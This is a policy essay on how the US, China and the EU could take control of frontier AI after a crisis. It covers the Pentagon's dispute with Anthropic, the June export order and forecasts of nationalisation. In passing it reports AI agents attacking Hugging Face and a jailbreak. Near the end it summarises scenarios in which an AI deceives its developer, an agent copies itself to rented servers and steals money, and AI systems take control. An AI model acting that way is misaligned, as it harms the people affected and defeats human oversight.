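Congress moved faster on chips, where a suspected foreign rival united the parties more quickly than an accident at an American laboratory had. In November a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset drew new attention to older allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, had helped restricted chips reach China. Leaders of both parties in the House backed adding export controls to the annual defence bill, Lau and colleagues report. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The first angry hearings of December were about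 this scandal.

### How much of the sequence took place

Nobody with the power to order exceptional measures publicly declared that the July incident threatened the country's survival. OpenAI called it a warning shot, but a company has no power to suspend rights. The White House set up a body to plan for threats while praising AI's promise.

In the autumn of 2026, the public may have been readier to act than the president, whereas in the theory a leader persuades a hesitant public. Voters were worried, and much of the public was asking for more than the president offered. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But people who want a regulator would not necessarily accept emergency rule, and no official has yet asked them to accept it.

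The last step, breaking the rules, did not visibly happen in response to the July incident. The accord is voluntary, the Force only advises and coordinates, and existing agencies are to handle enforcement. The government's most forceful measure, the June export-control order against Anthropic, came about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The memorandum on military AI was also signed in June. Security officials were already involved in AI policy before the July incident, so it can explain only part of their present role.

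A muted response to a mild event says little about a severe one. Suppose there are two possibilities, equally likely at first. Under the first, governments have a low threshold and take exceptional measures after any alarming AI incident with a probability of 80%. Under the second, they have a high threshold and do so after a mild incident only 5% of the time. If no exceptional measures follow a mild incident, the chance that the threshold is low becomes:

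P(low threshold | no measures) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

These invented figures would cut the chance of a low threshold from 50% to 17%. But if governments with low and high thresholds would both take exceptional measures after an attack that killed thousands, the forecast for such an attack would not change. What happened in July is therefore good evidence against the idea that any alarming incident sets off a takeover, but it is poor evidence about what would follow a catastrophe.

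### What each side can make of it

Leicht published his essay before the accord, but the autumn's events fit his account of informal power. An intelligence chief chairs the new body, a defence official is designing the warning system, and the FBI has a seat on the Justice Department's task force. Bigo's criticism of the theory supports this reading, since responsibility has moved to security officials without anyone asking the public to accept an emergency. The warning system may matter most, because if laboratories report a breach first to a Pentagon official, security officials will have the earliest and fullest account of the next incident, including any evidence about whether it was an accident or an attack.

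Sceptics can answer that officials asked for audits but got only a timetable. Two of the Force's four leaders run civilian agencies, and its term may end in February. State attorneys general, private plaintiffs, Congress and foreign regulators are pursuing the companies separately, according to Crowell & Moring. Some plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. These separate actions show that power is dispersed, though the antitrust suits also show that dispersed power can hinder restraint.

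The same record disappoints people who want a public authority. The accord leaves frontier AI with the companies that Ackerman wants to confiscate, and lets them hire the auditor. Supporters of a treaty can point out that neither the accord nor the Force's published work limits the size of a training run. The SAFE draft comes closer to what they want, but its regulator would be American and could not bind a developer in China.

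The new bills also give these camps specific proposals to argue over before the next shock. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes quickly when a pressing problem, a finished proposal and a favourable mood coincide. In July the problem arose, but no finished proposal had broad support. By December there were three detailed bills, all of which would put a civilian department in charge. If none becomes law before a more serious incident, the Pentagon official's warning system may be the only national channel in place.

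## The legal powers a government could use, and how they were used in 2026

An American president facing a worse incident could act without waiting for Congress to pass one of these bills, because older laws already let the executive branch give orders to AI companies. In 2026 the executive branch used two kinds of power against Anthropic and threatened to use a third. Congress and the states wrote these laws for buying supplies, blocking trade or responding to disasters, so some apply to AI better than others. Most of them make it easier for the government to stop a model than to put it to use.

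| Power | Trigger | What it allows | Stop or use? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | National defence need, no declared emergency | Priority for government orders, allocation of scarce goods and services | Use of compute, perhaps of models | Normal prices, no power of seizure |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Blocking deals in which foreigners have an interest | Stop | Needs a foreign link, exempts informational material |
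| Export controls | Commerce Department's view of the risk | Requiring a licence before foreigners get an item | Stop | Formally covers only foreigners, uncertain fit with AI |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | A department's finding of risk | Excluding a supplier from government work | Stop, for that work only | Court review, no effect on other customers |
| State emergency statutes | Governor's declaration | Suspending rules, commandeering property | Both, on paper | Compensation, time limits, state borders |

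### Ordering a company to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders that promote the national defence and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Congress has widened the definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so responding to a serious cyberattack on the electricity grid would easily qualify.

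The Act would probably be most useful for getting compute. After an attack, the president could order the large cloud companies to run the government's work before other customers' work, and the government would pay the usual price. A commercial developer might then have to wait for the chips it needed to train its next model.

Getting a model on the government's own terms is harder. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for certain purposes. The Pentagon could have argued that Anthropic already sold Claude and had to serve the government first. Anthropic could have replied that it had never sold Claude without those limits, and that the Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms. The Commerce Department can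 override these exceptions. If it had, a court would have had to decide whether a right to be served first includes a right to a different product. The Pentagon did not carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on this.

A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier laboratory, though the Act also allows up to a year in prison. The Act doesn't let the government take over the company. The original version allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so Ackerman's plan to confiscate the laboratories under the Act would need a new law. A section of the conscription law does let the president seize and run a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote that section for factories that make articles and materials, and it requires the government to pay fair compensation.

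### Freezing foreign dealings

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents mostly use the Act for sanctions. If a foreign state used AI to attack American banks, the president could forbid American cloud companies from renting chips to customers linked to that state, or American businesses from dealing with its AI developers.

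The Act would have been of little use against OpenAI after the July incident because the incident had no foreign source. Congress also exempted informational materials such as books and films, and people who publish model weights would probably claim the same protection. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not authorise Trump's tariffs, so a president could not count on the courts to interpret it broadly.

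Freezing an asset does not change who owns it or let the government run it. The president can confiscate foreign property under the Act only when the United States is in armed hostilities or a foreign power has attacked the country. The Act therefore gives the government considerable power to restrict foreigners but almost none to use an American laboratory's models.

### Commandeering property and paying for it

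State governors have broader powers on paper. Many state emergency statutes cover any man-made event that threatens life or property, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Many of these laws let a governor who has declared a disaster suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. California's law is the most relevant, because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there. It lets the governor commandeer property and personnel for a reasonable payment.

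A governor of California could therefore try to commandeer a model and the engineers who run it. But the weights may be on servers in another state, and the company would go to court immediately. Some states restricted these powers after COVID-19. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The Cato essay proposes similar limits for AI emergencies.

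The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. Two of the Court's rulings on government actions during the Second World War suggest that the amount owed depends heavily on what the government does. The government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and the Court later made it bear part of one owner's losses. The government also ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work, but the Court ruled that it owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

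If courts treated AI in the same way, a government might owe nothing for shutting a model down but could owe a very large sum for taking the weights and running them. A CNBC interviewer put Anthropic's value at almost $2 trillion after its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is more than the United States spends on defence in a year. But courts can settle compensation years later, so the cost might not restrain a frightened government in the first weeks of a crisis.

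### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over contract terms. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's Emil Michael describes much broader limits, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

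The talks collapsed in the winter. In February Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent the company two notices designating it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation implied that the military could not safely use Claude. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, because invoking it would have implied that the military needed Claude. The Pentagon meanwhile kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

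One notice relied on section 3252 of the military code, and the other on section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which deals with the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product the government buys. Anthropic had to challenge the notices in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on its designation under section 3252. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. She concluded that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising it. She permanently blocked the section 3252 designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA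 Designation*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the FASCSA designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

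*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a guide by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, sets out the majority's reasoning in more detail and criticises it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of the model, once it was in use. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They excused the lack of proper notice because of the urgency of the war. Contrary to Judge Lin, they also found that the Pentagon had acted because negotiations failed, not because of anything Anthropic said in public.

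The designation applies to the Pentagon's own systems and to contractors' work for it. Other federal agencies and everyone else can still buy Claude. Contractors may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products on Pentagon work, report this, and stop if the department tells them to. The law firm worries more about the precedent, because if the ability to withhold a service makes a supplier a risk, a cloud company that threatens to cut off the government over unpaid bills might also count as one.

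Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk.

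The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits, but ended up with the right to stop using it. Asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not use the model for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to allow. The dispute therefore gave the government no greater power to use Claude, though other laboratories now know how refusing may harm them.

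The majority's reasoning could still lead a government to want more control over the model. If a developer is a risk because it trains the model and can update it, so is one with friendlier terms, since it could change those terms later. A department that took this seriously would want its own copy of the weights and its own staff to retrain them, neither of which supply-chain law can provide.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

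Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group without some of those safeguards. American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it described as asking the model to read particular code and fix the flaws in it. The company said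 other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Neither side published enough for outsiders to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

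Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening, although the letter had not mentioned American users. Lawfare, a site on national security law, points out that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so the order worked as what Lawfare calls a global kill switch. If AI developers learn to identify which of their users are foreign nationals, a similar order could cut off only those users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to map which of their own users are foreign nationals.

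Even this narrower kind of order could slow a laboratory's research. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the laboratory's foreign researchers would need a licence to work on its newest model.

### The legal basis of the order

The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before letting any foreign national use the models. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user or be used for foreign military intelligence. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national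 security. Neither provision requires a declared emergency.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds the choice of Section 744.22 odd, because that section concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order covered every foreigner who was not a lawful resident of the United States, including Canadian civilians asking Fable 5 about their taxes. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

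The other objection is that Anthropic had not exported the models in the usual sense, because the weights stayed with the company while customers sent questions over the internet and received answers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented attempt to control the mere use of a model. The government could answer that a model that writes working attack code delivers something dangerous in its answers, wherever the weights are. Lawfare, writing before the letter became public, considered export law at least a plausible basis for the order, unlike the supply-chain designation.

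No court has decided who is right, because Anthropic complied and the government withdrew the order before a case could get far. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company challenging an order would usually have to show that it violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute.

### How access came back

More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering defensive work. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Cyber Security News (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 started to return the next day.

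The letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the arrangement as deeper collaboration, with new testing before release, shared information and joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, especially about access by foreigners.

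The licence requirement lasted 18 days, but the promises have no published end date. This fits Leicht's pattern of overreach and partial retreat better than most of his own examples, since the milder arrangement that remained also covers models Anthropic had not yet built. The arrangement is still far from lock-in, because the government's hold over the company depends on its ability to threaten another order, and a new president could drop the arrangement.

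In late June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the same request. The government issued no public order requiring the limited release. OpenAI may have agreed with the officials' concerns, but it had also just seen them restrict a competitor's models.

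### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gives the government a more regular way to see models early. A president can instruct federal agencies by executive order, but he cannot impose new duties on private companies unless a law authorises him to. The order's review of up to 30 days is therefore voluntary for companies. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the draft Trump dropped in May had a 90-day window, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks phoned him to argue that it would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

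The NSA's test for deciding which models are covered is classified, so a developer can guess whether its model will be covered but can't check. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was better at biology than at hacking could escape review. The NSA, which runs the test, also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own interest in models that are good at hacking.

The White House had not finished the details of this scheme when the Commerce Department sent its letter. The department then used export law to obtain promises about future releases that the White House could only have requested under the executive order.

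In October, Michael said he would use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He also leads the work on the early-warning system for the president's Super Intelligence Force, so the official who hears first about a laboratory's failures has publicly threatened uncooperative laboratories. This could make companies report quickly, but it could also make them wary of writing down anything that might later justify an order.

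However, the Commerce Department runs export controls, not his department. Congress meant them to control exports, so a judge might scrutinize an order more closely if it followed a public threat to punish uncooperative companies. Evidence of that kind was decisive in Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon, though the D.C. Circuit was more willing to accept the government's stated reasons.

### Beijing's and Brussels' powers

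China has a general emergency system that officials are extending to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four phases, which are prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for companies that offer generative AI sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

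The Chinese government also has a stronger everyday power to stop models than the US government does. Since 2023, developers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register them and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, a service must, among other things, uphold "core socialist values". A regulator could delay a model's release just by delaying the assessment.

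The country's Emergency Response Law lets authorities at county level and above requisition property in an emergency if they return it afterwards and pay compensation. That property could include a data centre, so the law might give officials some power to use AI as well as to stop it. Zhang and colleagues think the system for dealing with catastrophes is still immature, because existing rules mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want regulators to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and commit to safety measures in advance.

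The European Union's power is narrower and more formal. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

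The AI Act gives the European Commission no right to run a model for its own purposes, and an order to withdraw a model would not stop anyone from training its successor in California. The Commission would also depend on companies for early news of a crisis. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers agree to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two days before most of them stopped, so a similar attack could be mostly over before a report was due.

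Europeans lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of a letter from Washington that their governments had no say in. A week earlier, Simon Koser, co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, had told Buntz that European companies and governments might prefer the French developer Mistral if AI became a matter of national security. Each such order gives foreign customers another reason to leave, which costs American laboratories revenue and eventually leaves fewer foreign customers for American orders to affect.

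### Control without a declared emergency

The American cases suggest that the first link in the chain does not require a government to openly set normal rules aside. The Commerce Department took a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, citing an ordinary regulation. No president had declared an AI emergency, and no catastrophe had occurred.

Courts were too slow to affect the June order. The D.C. Circuit took 205 days from Hegseth's notice to rule on the supply-chain designation. At that speed, a ruling on the June order would have come in early January 2027, about six months after the government had lifted it. An order that lasts a few weeks can change a company's behaviour and end before a judge examines it, unless the company wins a temporary ruling at the start. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation, which threatened its business for years, but settled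 over the June order when doing so would quickly restore its main product.

The evidence on the second link is mixed. The Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the NSA hold different powers, and they wanted different things from Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, while the Commerce Department worried that Fable 5's were too weak. But the president directs all three, so this division would protect the companies less if he decided to coordinate them. Only governors, the courts and Congress are outside his control.

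None of these measures gave officials the model weights or made Anthropic's staff work for them. The government's use of frontier models still depended on contracts with companies willing to sell. Threatening to stop a laboratory's sales can get the government better terms, so the power to block sales may also give it some power to use the models. Such pressure worked when the government asked for testing, information and delays, which were relatively minor concessions for Anthropic. It failed when the Pentagon asked for uses that Anthropic's leaders thought wrong. After an attack with many victims, the same leaders might well agree to uses they had refused in February, and the government would then get those uses without seizing anything.

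## Forecasts of who would end up in control

By December 2026 the American government had temporarily taken two models off the market and excluded a laboratory from military work, but it was not running a frontier laboratory. A worse incident could give control of AI to the president and a few advisers, a military or intelligence agency, a single laboratory, a civilian regulator, or several bodies at once. Each currently has only some of what it would need to exercise that control.

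| Who | Crisis that favours it | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| President and close advisers | A rival's sudden lead, or an attack that calls for orders to many agencies | Weights, compute and technical staff of their own |
| Military or intelligence agency | An attack by a foreign state, especially if the armed forces already rely on frontier models | General authority over companies at home, and people who can train new models |
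| Single laboratory | A disaster that officials blame on its rivals or on open models | Legal authority, armed force and a secure supply of chips |
| Civilian regulator | A domestic accident with no hostile culprit, once Congress has passed a law | Intelligence on foreign threats and, so far, a statute |
| Several bodies | An event of unclear cause, or one that crosses borders | Anyone who can quickly give an order that binds them all |

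The president would have an early advantage in an American crisis because he directs the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the NSA, but he would still need a company or agency to run a model for him.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, lists four developments that could bring the state closer to taking over:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger
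- a training run or release that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Military dependence would help the Pentagon most, since commanders would want guaranteed access and the right to override a supplier's limits. The first two could just as easily strengthen a civilian regulator. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, and the bills before Congress would give the department real powers.

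When several bodies share control, it may be hard for outsiders to recognise. The Commerce Department issued the June order against Anthropic, but Amazon's cloud business had first alerted officials to the possible jailbreak, according to press reports cited in a Cairo Review essay. The essay predicts that cloud companies will become something like regulators, because they host the models and can see how customers use them. A cloud company can also cut off a model without an emergency law if its contract allows it.

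China's leadership already has most of the power to stop a model. The Cairo Review predicts that it will steer laboratories through registration, access to compute and procurement rather than seize them, since a takeover might drive away the researchers who make them useful. jhallard makes a similar argument about American laboratories, though the Chinese government faces far fewer legal obstacles.

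### Cheng and Katzke's forecast

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the US government would gain control of frontier AI one policy at a time. They were arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* had predicted a government-led AI project, comparable to the Manhattan Project, by 2027 or 2028.

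Cheng and Katzke thought full nationalisation would be a last resort. Several frontier laboratories belonged to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, and American politicians had favoured private competition since the 1980s. Officials also had little need to own a laboratory if they mainly wanted a say over weapons, hacking and China's access to the technology. Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of measures, including closer oversight, limits on customers, controls on research and government shareholdings. They expected officials to combine as many as each new threat seemed to require, until regulation became hard to distinguish from nationalisation.

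Events have supported the main prediction. The government does not own any American laboratory, and it has not bought shares in one or appointed its directors. But officials have restricted customers, arranged early access to models and reportedly asked for a pause in one field of research. Cheng and Katzke also predicted that Washington would not slow frontier development as a whole without an international agreement that included China. That has held too. The government delayed particular releases, but OpenAI itself decided to delay its training runs after the July incident.

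The forecasts were less accurate about how control would grow. They described a steady increase, but President Biden's order was revoked in January 2025 and the June licence requirement lasted 18 days. Much of the government's influence in 2026 also came from requests and threats rather than settled policies.

A larger problem is that almost any outcome would have confirmed Cheng and Katzke's forecast of soft nationalisation, which covers nearly everything between ordinary regulation and outright ownership. Only a government that did almost nothing or took over completely would have proved them wrong. Aschenbrenner's forecast cannot be checked yet because its deadline has not passed.

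The forecast is also less informative about a severe crisis than its headline suggests. In the most extreme of Cheng and Katzke's three illustrative scenarios, set in 2035, a start-up's method for designing vaccines turns out to make targeted bioweapons easy to develop. The government buys the whole company and bans private research on the method. So they too could imagine a takeover if the danger was great enough. An early critic went further and argued that a government truly afraid of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles.

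The Cairo Review makes a similar forecast with stages that are easier to check. The government first gains access to what laboratories are doing, then attaches conditions to training and release, and then brings laboratories into classified work and directs some of their capacity. It seriously considers a full takeover only if these stages disappoint officials or a crisis intervenes. By December the first stage was partly in place, the second existed mainly as informal pressure, and the third had not gone beyond contracts. The essay also predicted that further incidents would end the confusion over who may hold back a model, but the confusion continued after the attack on Hugging Face, which led to a voluntary accord and no new legal authority.

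### What the betting and forecasting sites show

Several websites publish odds on a government takeover. PredictMarketCap (2026) and Octagon AI give prices from Kalshi, where traders bet real money. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) combines the forecasts of 82 people. Manifold, which uses play money, has run several questions, including *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* and *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*.

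| What has to happen | Source and date | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| US government to "take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030" | Manifold, November 2024 | 37% |
| OpenAI to be "nationalized or have the Defense Production Act applied to it by mid 2030" | Manifold, February 2025 | 31% |
| "Any frontier AI company, 'soft nationalization'", by 1 January 2030 | Manifold, June 2025 | 78% |
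| "Any frontier AI company, 'hard nationalization'", by 1 January 2030 | Manifold, June 2025 | 47% |
| Federal government "assumes ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory before 2029 | Manifold, September 2025 | 23% |
| US government to "take control of any US AI company or project before 2029" | Metaculus, November 2025 | 20% |
| US government "has taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030 | PredictMarketCap, 18 March 2026 | 37% |
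| The same Kalshi question | Octagon AI, June 2026 | 40% |

None of these questions is conditional on an AI incident, so none of them answers the question of what a crisis would do. A single number combines two different worlds:

P(control) = P(incident) × P(control | incident) + P(no incident) × P(control | no incident)

Kalshi's 40% chance of government control doesn't show how much a crisis would change the odds. If, to use invented figures, a serious incident before 2030 has a 50% chance, the 40% could reflect a 70% chance of government control after an incident and 10% without one, a difference of 60 points. It could equally reflect chances of 45% and 35%, a difference of only 10 points. The questions also don't cover who within the government would be in charge.

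The estimates are also easily moved. Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts traded on the Kalshi question, each paying a dollar at most, so very little money was at stake. The price fell nine points on 16 April and rose nine points two days later, with no obvious news to explain either move. The essay *Situational Awareness* had raised Manifold's estimate for OpenAI by 15 points when it was published.

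Much of the spread in forecasts comes from how they define nationalisation. Manifold's most detailed question counts a company as hard-nationalised if the government gets majority ownership or controls most of what the company does, for instance by approving its executives and owning its research. Soft nationalisation requires the government to meet at least one condition in two of three areas (management, operations and finance). The June order arguably met an operational condition for 18 days, because Anthropic needed permission to serve any foreign customer. Nothing in 2026 clearly met a condition in management or finance. By this test soft nationalisation had not happened, though Cheng and Katzke could fairly say it was under way. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* shows similar odds for the two categories, 75% and 40%, but only two people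 had forecast on it.

Prices on a government stake moved even more sharply. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports that the odds for OpenAI rose from 14% to 64% within days, and that much of the rise came from statements rather than signed legislation. By mid-July, Accrue listed a market on whether the US federal government would take a stake in OpenAI at 16%, and one on Anthropic at 20%, each with about $1,000 traded. A stake would not necessarily give the government control. It already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, whose executives still run the company.

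History gives a rough hint of how an emergency might affect who ends up in control. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important innovations since 1886, including the laser and the digital computer. By one count, the American government controlled about 35% of those from the world wars and the Cold War and 19% of the others. This count defines control as making at least half of the important decisions on development and deployment. The list has fewer than thirty entries, though, and a world war is a much longer and larger emergency than a cyberattack.

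### Games about an AI crisis

Crisis games come closer to the right question because players respond to a specific event. RAND has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, first on nuclear and cyber crises. Players act as senior advisers at a White House meeting just after something has gone badly wrong, then return to the present to discuss what could have prevented it. In an AI version called *Robot Insurgency*, people with policy and technical experience respond to deadly cyberattacks that AI systems are carrying out on the United States. They don't know whether a foreign state, some other group or the AI systems themselves are behind the attacks. Much of the discussion was about how to find out, because the sensible response to a hostile government is very different from the response to a runaway system.

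That result is consistent with the July incident. Outsiders did not know at first whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an early guess about the culprit could have determined which body took charge.

The game Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher helped design, covers years instead of a single day. Players lead governments and AI companies through several rounds, choosing what to build and whom to cooperate with, while facilitators decide the results. In a review drawing on 43 games over four years, the facilitators reported that they often saw races that destabilised the world, clashes between company and national interests, and international agreements that players struggled to keep intact. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. The review does not estimate how often each kind of player would end up in control.

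The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop games while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*. Players take roles such as the American president, the head of the leading laboratory, China's leadership and the AI systems. The group used the games to explore how these actors might react at each stage of the scenario.

AI crisis games are weak evidence of what real officials would do. A player who seizes a data centre doesn't have to win a lawsuit, calm investors or persuade researchers to keep working. The facilitator decides whether an order succeeds, so seizure will often work in games run by someone who thinks it is easy. People who volunteer for these games have usually thought about AI more than a cabinet secretary has, and they may take dramatic steps to keep the game interesting. The rules also change between runs, so even a large number of games is hard to treat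 as a sample. Games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as a shutdown order that no player knows how to send.

### Two sets of scenarios

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads the AI race. In October 2027 someone leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's latest AI system may be deceiving the company. The government sets up an oversight committee of officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps racing, and the AI systems eventually take control from everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and regains control of the technology, and its few members are left in charge of the world's most powerful AI systems.

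*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a warning shot similar to the Hugging Face incident but larger. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000 through scams and theft before the American military's Cyber Command, several cloud companies and Nova's developer shut the copies down. The president calls for a pause on releases. A few years later, in one ending, a treaty allows a handful of licensed companies to build advanced AI under international inspection. In the other, cooperation weakens and the leading company runs its best research agents on classified computers at the Department of Energy.

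The CFG scenario "Arms race" involves no disaster. A company shows the National Security Council that its model can find unknown software flaws by itself. The president, afraid that China will catch up, brings three laboratories into a secret project that only 200 trusted people know about. The leading company asks for an exclusive deal but doesn't get one.

These stories can help check whether one step could plausibly lead to the next, but they are not evidence of how likely the outcomes are. Their detail can make them seem more probable than they are. A story in which a memo leaks, officials form a committee and employees then save the chief executive can't be more likely than the leak alone. Nova's two endings also show how much depends on later events, since the same incident leads to licensed companies in one and a classified government project in the other.

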